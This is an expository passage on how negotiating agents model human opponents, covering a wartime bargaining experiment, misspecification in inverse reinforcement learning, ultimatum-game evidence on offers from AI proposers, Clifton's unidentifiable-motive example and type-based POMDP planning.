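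The experiment also did not test the claim that a richer theory of mind could make an agent do worse, because no agent in it had one. The claim may well be true. Pynadath and colleagues sensibly recommend improving a model of the person only where the improvement makes the interaction go better. To follow this advice, a designer has to test both versions of the model and compare the results.

The agent can be compared, without any new players, with a strategy that needs no model of the player: fighting on to the end in Slantchev72. That strategy would have brought the agent the 80 points mentioned above. The real agent averaged about 62 percent before subtracting any cost of troops, so it fell short by at least 18 points a game. The shortfall comes mainly from the agent's short horizon, and a better model of the player might have done little to reduce it. But it does mean that the agent's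 gains in this condition are no evidence that its model of the player was good enough, since an agent that wins seven battles in ten and plans with those odds can gain territory with almost any model.

Measuring success by territory could also hide some of the agent's losses. Pynadath and colleagues chose territory because one side's gain is the other's loss, which makes it easy to name a winner. But the agent's reward function also counts troops. Players lost 5,413 troops per game on average, and the agent lost as many, since both sides lose 2,000 in each battle. To the agent, those troops are worth more than 5 points of territory. If a player departed from the model in a way that prolonged the war without changing the final split of territory, this measure would show no harm, even though the agent's reward fell. The measure also ignores whether the player would be willing to deal with the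 agent again.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to negotiations that matter to people. None of the three papers on the experiment mentions a bonus for territory won or troops saved. A player who accepted 10 percent of an imaginary country may have wanted peace, or may have wanted to finish a session of four games and several surveys. If people bargain harder when they have something to lose, they would make fewer of the generous offers that let the agent benefit from the model's errors.

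## Why players declined to attack: objectives, risk or beliefs

When the agent in Powell28 turns down an offer, its model predicts that the player will attack, because she holds only 28 percent of the territory. Real players attacked 43 percent of the time. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that players may have valued their troops more than the model assumes, underestimated what they could gain from a battle, or preferred to end the dispute by agreement. They also recommend adding some risk aversion to models of uncertain people. Any of these changes could correct the prediction, but they would lead to different predictions about what the player would do in another game.

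### Three players who would not attack

If a battle costs the player c points' worth of troops, one round of fighting is worth

0.09 × 100 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.82 × 28 − c = 31.96 − c,

while waiting is worth 28. The model sets c at 2, so attacking comes out ahead by 1.96 points. Pynadath and colleagues supply the odds and the cost. The comparisons below, which change one assumption at a time, are a reconstruction and do not appear in their paper.

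Suppose that only the player's objectives differ from the model's. She knows the odds and is neutral about risk, but losing troops matters more to her than it does in the model. She will wait if the troops lost in a battle are worth more than 3.96 points to her, about twice the model's figure.

Suppose instead that she dislikes risk. Her satisfaction is the square root of the territory she holds, and she doesn't care about troops. Attacking gives her an average satisfaction of 0.09 × √100 + 0.82 × √28 = 5.24, and waiting gives her √28 = 5.29. She therefore waits, even though attacking would add almost four points to her average territory.

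She may also share the model's objectives and indifference to risk but have the wrong beliefs. If she correctly puts her chance of losing the war in one battle at 9 percent, and her chance of winning it at p, attacking is worth 100p + 28 × (0.91 − p) − 2. This is less than 28 when p is below about 6.3 percent. The experimenters hid the odds from players, so an error of three percentage points is plausible.

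A longer war would not lead any of these players to attack. A player who judges that one battle would worsen her position would also judge that a second would worsen it further.

Two smaller departures can together stop a player from attacking, even when neither would alone. For example, a player who values the troops at 3 points and puts her chance of winning at 7.5 percent expects 27.88 points from attacking, so she waits.

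Careless play alone cannot explain the attack rate of 43 percent. A player who shares the model's objectives and beliefs but sometimes picks the worse option by mistake would still attack more than half the time. Giving every player the same high troop cost does not reproduce the rate either, because the model then predicts no attacks. A designer has to change one of the three assumptions (objectives, risk or beliefs) and also assume that players differ from one another or choose with some randomness.

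### The same players in other wars

The table shows what one player of each kind would do in Powell28 and in three altered versions of it, with the value she puts on attacking and on waiting. The troop-saver values the troops lost in a battle at 6 points. The risk-averse player has the square-root satisfaction described above. The pessimist thinks a battle gives her only a 3 percent chance of winning the war.

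| Version of the game | Troop-saver | Risk-averse player | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell28 as played | waits (25.96 against 28) | waits (5.24 against 5.29) | waits (25.64 against 28) |
| Battles cost no troops | attacks (31.96 against 28) | waits (5.24 against 5.29) | waits (27.64 against 28) |
| Player starts with 20 percent | waits (19.4 against 20) | attacks (4.57 against 4.47) | waits (18.6 against 20) |
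| Player knows the true odds | waits (25.96 against 28) | waits (5.24 against 5.29) | attacks (29.96 against 28) |

In the original game, none of the three players attacks the agent, so it makes no difference which one it faces. If a designer raises the troop cost in the model to 6 points, the model will predict all three correctly, and no further data from that game would be evidence against the change.

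Suppose the designer reuses the repaired model in a version of the game that displays the odds of battle, and the player is a pessimist. Once she sees the true odds, she will attack if the agent refuses her offer. The repaired model predicts that she won't, so an agent that acts on it will hold out for the 72 percent it already has. If she offers 71, the agent refuses, she attacks, and the agent averages 66.04 points. With the original model, the agent would have accepted the 71, so the repair leaves it about five points worse off on average.

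Pynadath and colleagues propose to test a modified model by repeating their method. That would be a good test if the new experiment changed the cost of battle, the starting shares or what players know. It would also help to ask players to estimate the odds, which the survey during play did not do.

### How players rated their games

After each game, players filled in a questionnaire based on the Subjective Value Index, which psychologists use to measure what people care about in a negotiation. It asks players to rate, from 1 to 7, how they feel about the outcome, the process, their relationship with the opponent, and themselves.

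If players had shared the model's objectives, their satisfaction with the outcome should have depended largely on the territory they finished with. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between the two, so territory accounts for about an eighth of the variation in satisfaction. They had expected a weak relationship because earlier research on negotiation had found one. Satisfaction correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.41, with the gap between the territory a player finished with and the territory she had tried to keep in her opening offer.

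Troops seem to have mattered to players much more than they matter in the model. The correlation between troops lost and satisfaction with the outcome was −0.36, as strong as the one for territory. Dividing each correlation by the spread of that quantity gives a rough exchange rate, which Wang and colleagues do not calculate: the 2,000 troops lost in a battle were associated with as large a drop in satisfaction as 12 points of territory. Players lost most troops in long wars, where they had also failed to reach an agreement, so the figure includes some of their disappointment over that failure and is weaker support for the troop-saver than it may appear.

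Agreement itself was associated with higher ratings. In the 520 games that ended in agreement, players rated the outcome at 4.35 on average and the relationship with their opponent at 4.42. In the other 435 games, the averages were 3.52 and 2.26. Players who won all the territory, which they could do only by military victory, were less satisfied on all four measures than players who won an above-average share but not all of it, nearly always by agreement.

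This last comparison is less relevant to the decision to attack than it seems, because no generous settlement was available in Powell28. A deal there left the player with at most 29 percent, below the average share of 34 percent, and players with below-average shares rated the outcome and the process about the same as players who had won everything.

In the Powell games, ratings were also lower when either side had attacked, and which side attacked made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that players valued "peace" and did not merely resent being attacked. A player who values peace at 5 points, and otherwise agrees with the model, would wait in all four versions of the game in the table. She would still wait if battles caused no troop losses, so a designer who thought she was waiting to save troops would wrongly predict that she would attack.

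The evidence that players valued peace for its own sake is uncertain because peace and agreement often occurred together. About 71 of the roughly 120 peaceful Powell games were Powell72 games that ended when the agent accepted the player's first offer. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the territory players finished with, but that adjustment does not separate the pleasure of avoiding war from the pleasure of a quick deal.

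Players gave these ratings after they knew how the game had ended, so none of the ratings is the utility that guided their choices. A player who attacks and loses everything will be unhappy even if attacking was the better gamble by her own standards, and a player who wins may regret her losses only once she has seen them. Players in Powell28 started a war in most of their games, although games with attacks got lower ratings. If a battle's troops had been worth 12 points to them when they decided, hardly anyone would have attacked. To learn what guided the decision, an experimenter would need to ask players beforehand how satisfied they expected to be with each possible result and how likely they thought it was.

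### Fitting weights to a person who plans differently

A designer could ignore the ratings and work out a player's objectives from what she did. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, does this by inferring a reward function from behaviour. It needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person with a given reward would act. If the assumption is wrong, the designer will attribute behaviour to the player's objectives when it came from the way she plans.

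Suppose a learner tries to estimate c, the value a player of the wartime game puts on the troops lost in a battle, by observing whether she attacks from many different starting shares of the territory. It assumes that she knows the odds, plans optimally and has a linear reward. Under these assumptions, she should attack whenever her share is below (9 − c)/0.18 percent.

The risk-averse player attacks when she holds less than 25 percent, so the learner concludes that c, the value she places on troops, is 4.5, when it is actually 0. The pessimist attacks when she holds less than 8.3 percent, so the learner concludes that c is 7.5, when it is actually 2. In both cases the fitted model reproduces every decision the learner has seen, so checking it against more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

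The error appears when the game changes. If players lose half as many troops in battle, the learner halves the pessimist's cost to 3.75 and predicts that she will attack once the chance of victory reaches 28 percent. She will still wait, because she thinks her chance of victory is too small to justify even the smaller losses.

This inference can be tested on the wartime agent because its true weights are public. In Slantchev72, the agent accepts 30 percent of the territory at the start of a war that it would probably win. An observer who assumed that it planned for all 15 rounds would have to conclude that it valued the troops lost in each battle at more than nine points of territory. The designers had set this value at two points, and the agent accepted so little territory because its planning horizon was short.

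This shortsightedness, which researchers call *myopia*, also misleads learners in simulations. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent on a grid with one reward nearby and another further away. The agent looks at most four steps ahead, so it goes to the nearby reward without considering the other. A learner that assumes the agent plans far ahead infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. The same paper compares learners that know what kind of irrationality they face with learners that always assume near-optimal behaviour. The wrong assumption impaired the inference far more than the irrationality did.

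How much this matters depends on how the designer will use the weights. If the agent will play the same game with the same player, it only needs to predict her choices, and a wrong reward that reproduces them is good enough. It needs the right reward to play a different game with her or to make her an offer she will be glad she accepted.

### How much error a behavioural model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out mathematically which mistakes in the behavioural model are harmless. They compare three standard models. Under *optimality*, the person always takes a best action. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, she takes better actions more often, and the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking the action and then playing optimally, and β sets how consistent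 she is. Under *maximal causal entropy*, she maximises her reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

The learner assumes one behavioural model, but the person's behaviour follows another. Skalse and Abate call the assumed model robust to this difference if the learner is still sure to infer a reward equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent under their weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and under their stronger standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

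The optimality model is not robust to any departure by either standard. The Boltzmann model is robust by the weaker standard as long as the person takes every action sometimes and takes her truly best actions most often. By the stronger standard, it is robust only to a wrong value of β, which scales all the weights by the same factor and does not change the ranking. The maximal causal entropy model is likewise robust by the stronger standard only to an error in the size of the bonus for unpredictability.

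The weaker guarantee does not cover the pessimist. Given her reward and the true odds, attacking from 28 percent is the better choice. But she underrates her chances, so she will usually wait, even if she chooses with some randomness. A Boltzmann learner that assumes she knows the odds will therefore wrongly infer that waiting is the better choice for her.

Skalse and Abate also find that none of the three standard models is robust when the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor or the transition function. The learner makes the second mistake when a player has false beliefs about the odds of battle, because she plans with one transition function while the learner assumes another.

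A linear reward leaves the learner fewer rewards to choose from, but Skalse and Abate show that such limits do not greatly change which departures the learner can tolerate. A narrow enough limit can still remove particular failures. In the wartime game, limiting the reward to territory and troops lets the learner find a single value for c, but it also means the learner can account for the pessimist's false belief only through that value.

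Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these results are limited because two rewards either count as equivalent or don't, so a tiny error fails the test just as a huge one does. The results also assume a learner with unlimited data, as the two note in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), an article for a wider readership.

### When errors stay small

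Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how large the error in the inferred reward can get. They first show that when actions vary continuously, then for any set of observed actions, however accurate the learner's model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by altering her probabilities at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

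Their second result gives conditions under which the error stays in proportion to the fault in the model:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c′) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction.

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is averaged over the situations the person reaches. The constant c′ measures how sharply the probability of her actions depends on the reward.

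The bound requires that exactly one reward fits the data best, and that both the person's behaviour and the model's are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Many natural policies meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

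They also derive bounds for two particular biases: false beliefs about how the world works, and discounting the future too heavily. For either bias, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the bias. The bounds get looser as the discount factor approaches 1, which is when planning far ahead matters most.

In the wartime game, a small error in a player's belief about her chance of winning causes a proportionately small error in the learner's estimate of her troop cost, c. Suppose a player with 28 percent of the territory follows the Boltzmann model, the learner knows her β, and her only error is underestimating her chance of winning. Each percentage point of underestimation lowers the value she places on attacking by 0.72 points, and the learner raises its estimate of c by the same amount. If she puts her chance at 8 percent instead of 9, the learner infers a troop cost of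 2.72 instead of 2. For the pessimist, whose estimate is six points too low, it would infer 6.32.

Hong and colleagues tested their bound in simple grid worlds and in a game of landing a spacecraft, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. In one experiment, ten people flew the craft and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then gave the learner human models ranging from near-optimal flying to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and small faults in the model did not produce large errors.

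This is encouraging, but the experiment made the problem easier than it usually is. The learner was looking for only one number, and each model in the series was a blend of optimal flying and the behaviour the learner was trying to explain. A designer improving a model of a negotiator doesn't have the right answer to blend in, so she may raise the troop cost when she should have changed the beliefs.

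### The disagreement over small errors

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much less optimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters. That distance can be small when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, and large when they rank them identically. Skalse and Abate add that real data are rarely enough to identify a single reward, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds.

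One measure of the difference between two rewards runs from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the order is reversed. By this measure, a small change in the person's behaviour can produce an error close to the maximum under any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models. If the learner's discount factor or transition function is even slightly wrong, the error can reach half the maximum. The Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong β.

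The reason is easiest to see with a player who is nearly indifferent. If c is 3.9, attacking from 28 percent is slightly better for her than waiting, and if c is 4.0 it is slightly worse. With β = 1, she attacks 51.5 percent of the time in the first case and 49 percent in the second. A learner could easily mistake one case for the other and get her preference backwards.

She would lose almost nothing from this mistake, since her options differ in value by less than a tenth of a point. The mistake also matters little to the agent if it keeps modelling her as a Boltzmann player, because its prediction of how often she attacks barely changes. But if the agent uses the learned reward to model her as an optimal planner, its prediction switches from certain war to certain peace, and her choice between them changes the agent's payoff by about six points. An agent that learns reward weights from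 noisy behaviour should therefore also assume noise when it predicts what she will do next.

The two groups' results are compatible because they answer different questions. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for a given true reward, under conditions that exclude some difficult cases. Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee for every possible reward, so those difficult cases determine their answer. A designer therefore has reason to improve the human model, but also to check whether Hong and colleagues' conditions hold before relying on the weights.

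### Taking the weights to a new game

Even if the behavioural model is correct, a reward learned in one game may not work in another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for all three standard behavioural models, whenever the new game has a different transition function or the designer applies a different discount factor. Some rewards that are indistinguishable in the first game rank policies in opposite orders in the second.

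A player might see glory in winning the war, worth 50 points on top of the territory, and shame in losing it, worth minus 50. In Powell28 winning and losing are equally likely, so glory and shame cancel out on average, and she behaves the same as a player who cares only about territory and troops. If the chance of losing rises to 12 percent, the ordinary player still attacks from 28 percent, because attacking earns 29.12 points on average. The player who cares about glory and shame would average only 27.62 by attacking, so she waits. No amount of data from the original game could have distinguished the two players, and some motives are even harder to separate.

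*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more favourable result on transfer. If a person is not quite optimal for her true reward but a nearby reward would explain her behaviour, then with enough data the learned reward transfers about as well as her own behaviour does. This applies to people who are slightly mistaken about the objective or more erratic than the learner assumes, but not to people who never vary their choices, because the learner needs that variation to tell rewards apart.

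The pessimist would not satisfy the condition if the learner could use only territory and troops to explain her behaviour. When 2,000 troops are lost in each battle, the explanation requires a penalty of 3.75 points per thousand troops lost. When 1,000 are lost, it requires 6 points per thousand. When none are lost, no troop penalty can explain why she declines to attack from 28 percent. Her behaviour across all three games would at least show that the learner's model was wrong.

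An agent could also keep all the explanations that fit equally well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach to AI systems whose beliefs about the world are unknown, and derives bounds on what they might do in a changed environment. In the wartime game with free battles, the agent would have to allow for both an attack and a peaceful reply, and could then choose a threshold by weighing the loss in each case.

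A designer who can ask the player questions does not have to rely on behaviour in the game alone. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn linear weights from people's demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person nearby, so the demonstrations give a misleading weight for distance from that person. The robot detects which quantities the demonstrator attended to and discards the weights it inferred for the others. It then asks the demonstrator to choose between two movements that differ in a neglected quantity, and says which quantity to think about. In simulation, discarding the unreliable weights improved results by up to 30.8 percent over a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, discarding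 those weights and telling participants which quantity to think about each helped the robot recover the right weights.

A wartime negotiator could ask questions of the same kind. It could test how much the player values troops by offering her a choice between 28 percent of the territory with her army intact and 32 percent with 2,000 fewer troops. Both outcomes are certain, so she could not misjudge the odds. A choice between 28 percent for certain and an even chance of 18 or 40 percent would test her attitude to risk, with no troops lost either way. To learn her beliefs, the negotiator would have to ask her directly about the odds. Her answers could still mislead it, particularly if she suspects that it will use them to decide how little to offer her.

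## Ultimatum offers when behaviour cannot reveal the motive

The troop-saver and the pessimist both decline to attack in the original wartime game, so the agent can't tell from their behaviour which of them it faces. The same problem arises in the ultimatum game, the simplest bargaining game that experimenters use. In that game, one can calculate exactly what the agent should offer a person whose motive it can't identify, and what it stands to lose.

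### The game and how people play it

A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about her own money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this will offer the smallest amount the rules allow.

In the first ultimatum game experiment, in 1982, proposers offered 36.7 percent of the pot on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers, all from games played for real money. The average offer was 40.4 percent, and responders refused 16.2 percent of offers. Offers varied by place, averaging 26 percent in one experiment in Peru and 51 percent in one in Japan.

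Refusals are fairly rare because most offers are generous. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a survey of such experiments, most responders refuse offers of 20 percent or less. In a brain-imaging study, *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, responders refused 44.0 percent of the offers that gave them less than the proposer kept and 2.81 percent of the rest.

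Responders care about their share as well as the amount. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that enlarging the pot by 48 percent reduces refusals only as much as raising the offer by one percentage point of the pot. They also find that the refusal rate is about 13 percentage points higher in experiments where the responder states her acceptance threshold before she knows the offer than in those where she hears the offer and then answers it. An agent that asks a person for her threshold may therefore get a higher figure than she would insist on when answering an actual offer.

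### When the proposer is a machine

The design of an artificial proposer also depends on whether people treat its offers as they would a person's. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reviews older experiments, most of which found that responders accept unfair offers more readily from a computer than from a person. Newer results conflict.

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that people tolerate low offers more from machines than from people. Participants played once, for real money, and believed that their partner was either a person or an AI. The partner proposed to keep 90 cents of a dollar and give the participant 10. According to TechRound, a technology news site, 49.2 percent of those who thought the offer came from an AI accepted it, compared with 37.5 percent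 of those who thought it came from a person. Vijayakumar and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that AI decides by reason rather than feeling, which leads people to do the same.

Other experiments found no such difference. Treiman and colleagues had 213 people respond to 24 proposed splits of $10, half of them labelled as coming from an AI, and the label made no significant difference. *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that people generally treated algorithms and human opponents alike. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a longer game in which the two sides took turns making offers and delay reduced the value of a deal. Responders were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from a GPT-based agent as from a person, but became more willing when the agent's earnings might go to another participant.

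Some evidence even suggests the opposite. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, cite two experiments from 2025. Dvorak and colleagues found that responders raised the minimum they would accept when a language model made the offer. Borthakur and colleagues found that responders refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou also asked people in Britain and the United States what most others would consider appropriate. Participants thought it more acceptable to refuse an offer from a language model than one from a person, even though the model was acting on a person's behalf.

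These experiments differ in whether people play repeatedly, what they know about the machine, and who gets its money, so it is hard to tell which difference produced the conflicting results. A designer has no good reason to assume that people will accept less from a machine, and still needs to know why they refuse an offer.

### Two motives behind the same refusals

Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, considers two reasons a responder might reject a low offer. She may dislike unfair treatment enough to give up money to avoid it. Or she may want a reputation for refusing bad offers, because she expects to deal later with this proposer or with someone who is watching.

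Clifton puts both motives into one model. The pot is 1, the offer is s, and the responder regards anything below 0.4 as unfair. For an unfair offer,

value of accepting = s − F,

value of refusing = I,

where F is how much she dislikes accepting an unfair split and I is what she expects to gain in later games by refusing this one. She accepts an unfair offer only if s is greater than F + I. Offers of 0.4 or more involve neither term, and she accepts them all.

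Clifton compares two responders. One cares mainly about fairness (F = 0.15, I = 0.05) and the other mainly about reputation (F = 0.05, I = 0.15). F + I is 0.2 in each case, so both refuse every offer up to 0.2 and accept every offer above it. The two models are *unidentifiable* from this behaviour because any record of past games has the same probability under both.

Bayes' rule therefore has nothing to work with. Let L be the probability of the record under either model. If the agent starts with probability p for the reputation model, its probability after seeing the record is

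pL / (pL + (1 − p)L) = p.

A thousand games leave it exactly where it started.

Clifton thinks the problem will be worse between strategic parties than when a machine is only trying to learn what a person wants. The agent may need to model the responder's model of other players, which adds more explanations that could fit the same data. The responder may also want to hide her motive. A responder who is building a reputation refuses low offers so that proposers will think she can't bring herself to accept them.

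### The last offer

Now suppose the agent has watched the responder for as long as it likes and can make her one offer. Both know there will be no later games, so she has nothing to gain in future by refusing. Her threshold falls from F + I to F, which is 0.15 if she cares mainly about fairness and 0.05 if she cares mainly about reputation.

Only two offers are worth considering. An offer just above 0.15 leaves the agent with 0.85, and either responder accepts it. An offer just above 0.05 leaves it with 0.95 if she is the reputation-builder and nothing if she isn't. The low offer is better on average only if

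0.95p > 0.85, or p > 0.895.

The table compares agents that start from different assumptions. The last row adds an agent that ignores motives and offers slightly more than the highest offer she has refused.

| Agent's assumption | Offer, just above | Payoff if she cares about reputation | Payoff if she cares about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation, for certain | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Fairness, for certain | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
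| 50 percent reputation, 50 percent fairness | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 90 percent reputation, 10 percent fairness | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| None; relies on past refusals | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The agent needs such high confidence that the responder is a reputation-builder before making the low offer because one mistake loses much more than the other. If it takes a fairness-minded responder for a reputation-builder, it loses the 0.85 it could have had. If it makes the opposite mistake, it gives away 0.10 more than it needed to. The responder accepts that higher offer, so the agent doesn't see its mistake, as with the risk-averse person in the land dispute.

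Clifton uses the 90/10 prior to show that an agent can reason correctly from any amount of data and still make an offer that the responder refuses. He acknowledges that he chose the prior to produce a bad result. The prior only slightly favours the low offer, which is worth 0.855 on average against 0.85 for the high one, so the agent risks getting nothing for an expected gain of 0.005. If nine in ten responders with this record were reputation-builders, the low offer would earn slightly more over many games. Even a mildly risk-averse agent would make the higher offer.

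The best offer depends on how much a refusal would harm the agent, as well as on the probabilities. Clifton's wider worry is catastrophic conflict between parties who misjudge each other, as when one side mistakes a sincere nuclear threat for a bluff. In the ultimatum game, a refusal only leaves the agent with nothing. If a refusal also did damage worth as much as the pot, the reputation model would need a probability of about 0.949 to justify the low offer, so the agent with the 90/10 prior would offer 0.15.

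### Hedging without learning

A distribution over models lets the agent hedge here, but only if the weights are suitable. With half its probability on each motive, the agent makes an offer that suits both responders, which is also what it would offer if it were certain of the fairness model. The 90/10 agent behaves exactly like the one that is certain of the reputation model, and its offer suits only one responder. In this game, a well-chosen fixed model therefore does as well as an even distribution and takes half the modelling.

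Clifton's example gives another reason to doubt that a designer without accurate probabilities should settle for a fixed model. The agent's offer depends only on whether it puts the probability of the reputation model above 89.5 percent, so it makes the same offer at 5 percent as at 85. Rough probabilities may be good enough when one mistake is much worse than the other.

The example also supports Pynadath and colleagues' warning that a richer theory of mind can make an agent do worse. The agent that relies on past refusals has no theory about why she refused, and it gets 0.80 from either responder. The 90/10 agent models both motives but gets nothing if she cares about fairness. Modelling the motives can also help. The 50/50 agent earns 0.05 more than the agent with no theory because it infers that her threshold must fall in the last game.

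### Choosing a cautious offer

Clifton recommends giving the agent good priors and having it average over a large enough set of models. One-shot experiments can help set the prior. The 10-cent offer that Vijayakumar and colleagues used falls between the two thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15, so in a one-shot game Clifton's reputation-builder would accept it and his fairness-minded responder would refuse.

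When participants thought the offer came from a person, 62.5 percent refused. Even if everyone who accepted was a reputation-builder, the probability of the reputation model would be at most 37.5 percent. For offers from a supposed AI, the limit would be 49.2 percent. Both limits are far below 89.5 percent, so the agent should offer 0.15 whichever group is the better guide. This calculation is rough because it assumes that participants believed the game was a one-off, and because a dollar is a small pot. People refuse less when more money is at stake, so reputation-builders might make up a larger share of those who refuse low offers in high-stakes negotiations.

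Averaging over more models makes the agent more cautious still. Nothing in the responder's record limits her to Clifton's two pairs of numbers. Any F from 0 to 0.2 would fit, with I making up the difference. If the agent considers all these values equally likely, an offer of s up to 0.2 has a probability of s/0.2 of being enough, and its expected payoff is

(1 − s) × s/0.2.

The expected payoff rises with the offer until s = 0.2, where it reaches 0.80. An offer of 0.15 is worth about 0.64. The agent that averages over the whole range therefore offers 0.2, the same as the agent that does not model motives.

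Another approach uses no probabilities. The agent works out the worst result of each offer and picks the offer whose worst result is best. With Clifton's two models, it offers just above 0.15 and is guaranteed just under 0.85. With every F from 0 to 0.2, it offers just above 0.20 and is guaranteed just under 0.80. Whenever it faces the reputation-builder, the agent gives up about 0.10 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and it makes the same offer however likely she is. If the agent had good evidence that 99 percent of responders were like her, this would be a poor way to bargain.

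An agent that chooses for the worst case must also decide which cases to include. Suppose the responder had been accepting some offers she disliked because she didn't want to seem difficult. Refusing would then have lost her future business, so the value of I would be negative. With F = 0.3 and I = −0.1, her record is the same as before, but in the last game she refuses anything up to 0.3. An agent that allows for this possibility has to offer more than her past behaviour suggests. If it puts no limit on F, it has to offer 0.4, the point at which she stops regarding the split as unfair, and keep 0.6.

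### Evidence of a different kind

The agent could avoid the dilemma if it knew what the responder would accept. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, give some of their simulated proposers this knowledge. These proposers offer half the pot to receivers who would refuse less and a tenth to everyone else. They spread fairness more effectively than simulated proposers that always offer half. Song and colleagues call this foreknowledge an idealisation and suggest that a real system might approximate it by, among other methods, learning from past actions. In Clifton's example, the agent could learn the responder's old threshold from past actions to any precision, but not her new one.

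Learning the motive before making its offer would help the agent only modestly, raising its average from 0.85 to 0.90 when the prior is 50/50. The gain is largest, at about 0.09 of the pot, when the agent is on the borderline between the two offers. An expensive investigation would not be worthwhile unless the agent expected to use the answer many times.

An anonymous game played once is the obvious way to tell the motives apart, because it removes any gain from reputation and leaves F as the only motive. Clifton points out that experimenters make their games anonymous for this reason. The method works only if the responder believes that nobody will later hold her answer against her or reward her for it.

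Experimenters can also change what a refusal does. In the *impunity game*, a responder who refuses loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports that participants refused 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game. If people refused only because they couldn't bear to accept a bad offer, which is how Clifton's F works, they should have refused about as often in both. Most of those who refused in the ultimatum game apparently did so because it also took away the proposer's share.

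That result still doesn't separate fairness from reputation. In the impunity game, a responder who dislikes unequal outcomes has no reason to refuse, since refusing makes the outcome more unequal. A responder who wants to deter low offers also has little reason to refuse, because the proposer loses nothing when she does. The comparison rules out one version of the fairness motive but leaves the agent about as unsure as before of what the responder will do in the last game.

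Treiman and colleagues told about half their participants that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. These participants refused more unfair offers than the others did, and both groups treated fair offers alike. Clifton's reputation motive, giving up money now for better offers later, could explain this, but in a second experiment people also refused more when only others would meet the AI. So an agent can't assume that a responder who will never play again has stopped caring about the future. If she thinks its next version will learn from her answer, she may refuse its last offer to benefit strangers.

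The experiment also shows why an agent can't easily run its own tests. Suppose it starts from a 50/50 prior and uses an earlier game to offer the responder 0.10, which would separate the two motives if no other game followed. Here another game does follow, and the agent will use her answer to decide what to offer in it. If she is the reputation-builder and accepts, the 0.10 is worth only 0.05 to her, because she dislikes an unfair split by 0.05. The agent then offers her just over 0.05 in the last game, which is worth almost nothing to her. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but the agent offers just over 0.15 in the last game, which is worth about 0.10 to her. She therefore does better to refuse, as the fairness-minded responder would, so the agent earns nothing from the test game and enters the last one with its 50/50 belief unchanged.

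## Negotiators that keep several models of the opponent

Clifton's two responders left identical records, so observing them could not change the agent's probabilities. In most negotiations, though, the candidate models differ in some of their predictions. A buyer who can afford 70 may accept a price that a buyer with only 40 has to refuse, so the seller can learn something from her answer about which buyer it faces. An agent that keeps several models can take this into account when planning its offers.

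### Making the opponent's type part of the state

As in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, the state includes a model of the other party, here called her type.

1. The designer lists the types of opponent the agent might face, computes a policy for each, and gives each a starting probability.
2. The type joins the visible situation (the round, the last offer) in the state. It stays the same throughout, and the agent never sees it.
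3. The transition function uses each type's policy to predict her replies, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the types after each reply.
4. Solving the POMDP gives the agent an offer for every combination of situation and belief.

*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) notes that the visible situation and the current belief together summarise everything in the history that matters for planning, so the agent does not have to remember the whole negotiation.

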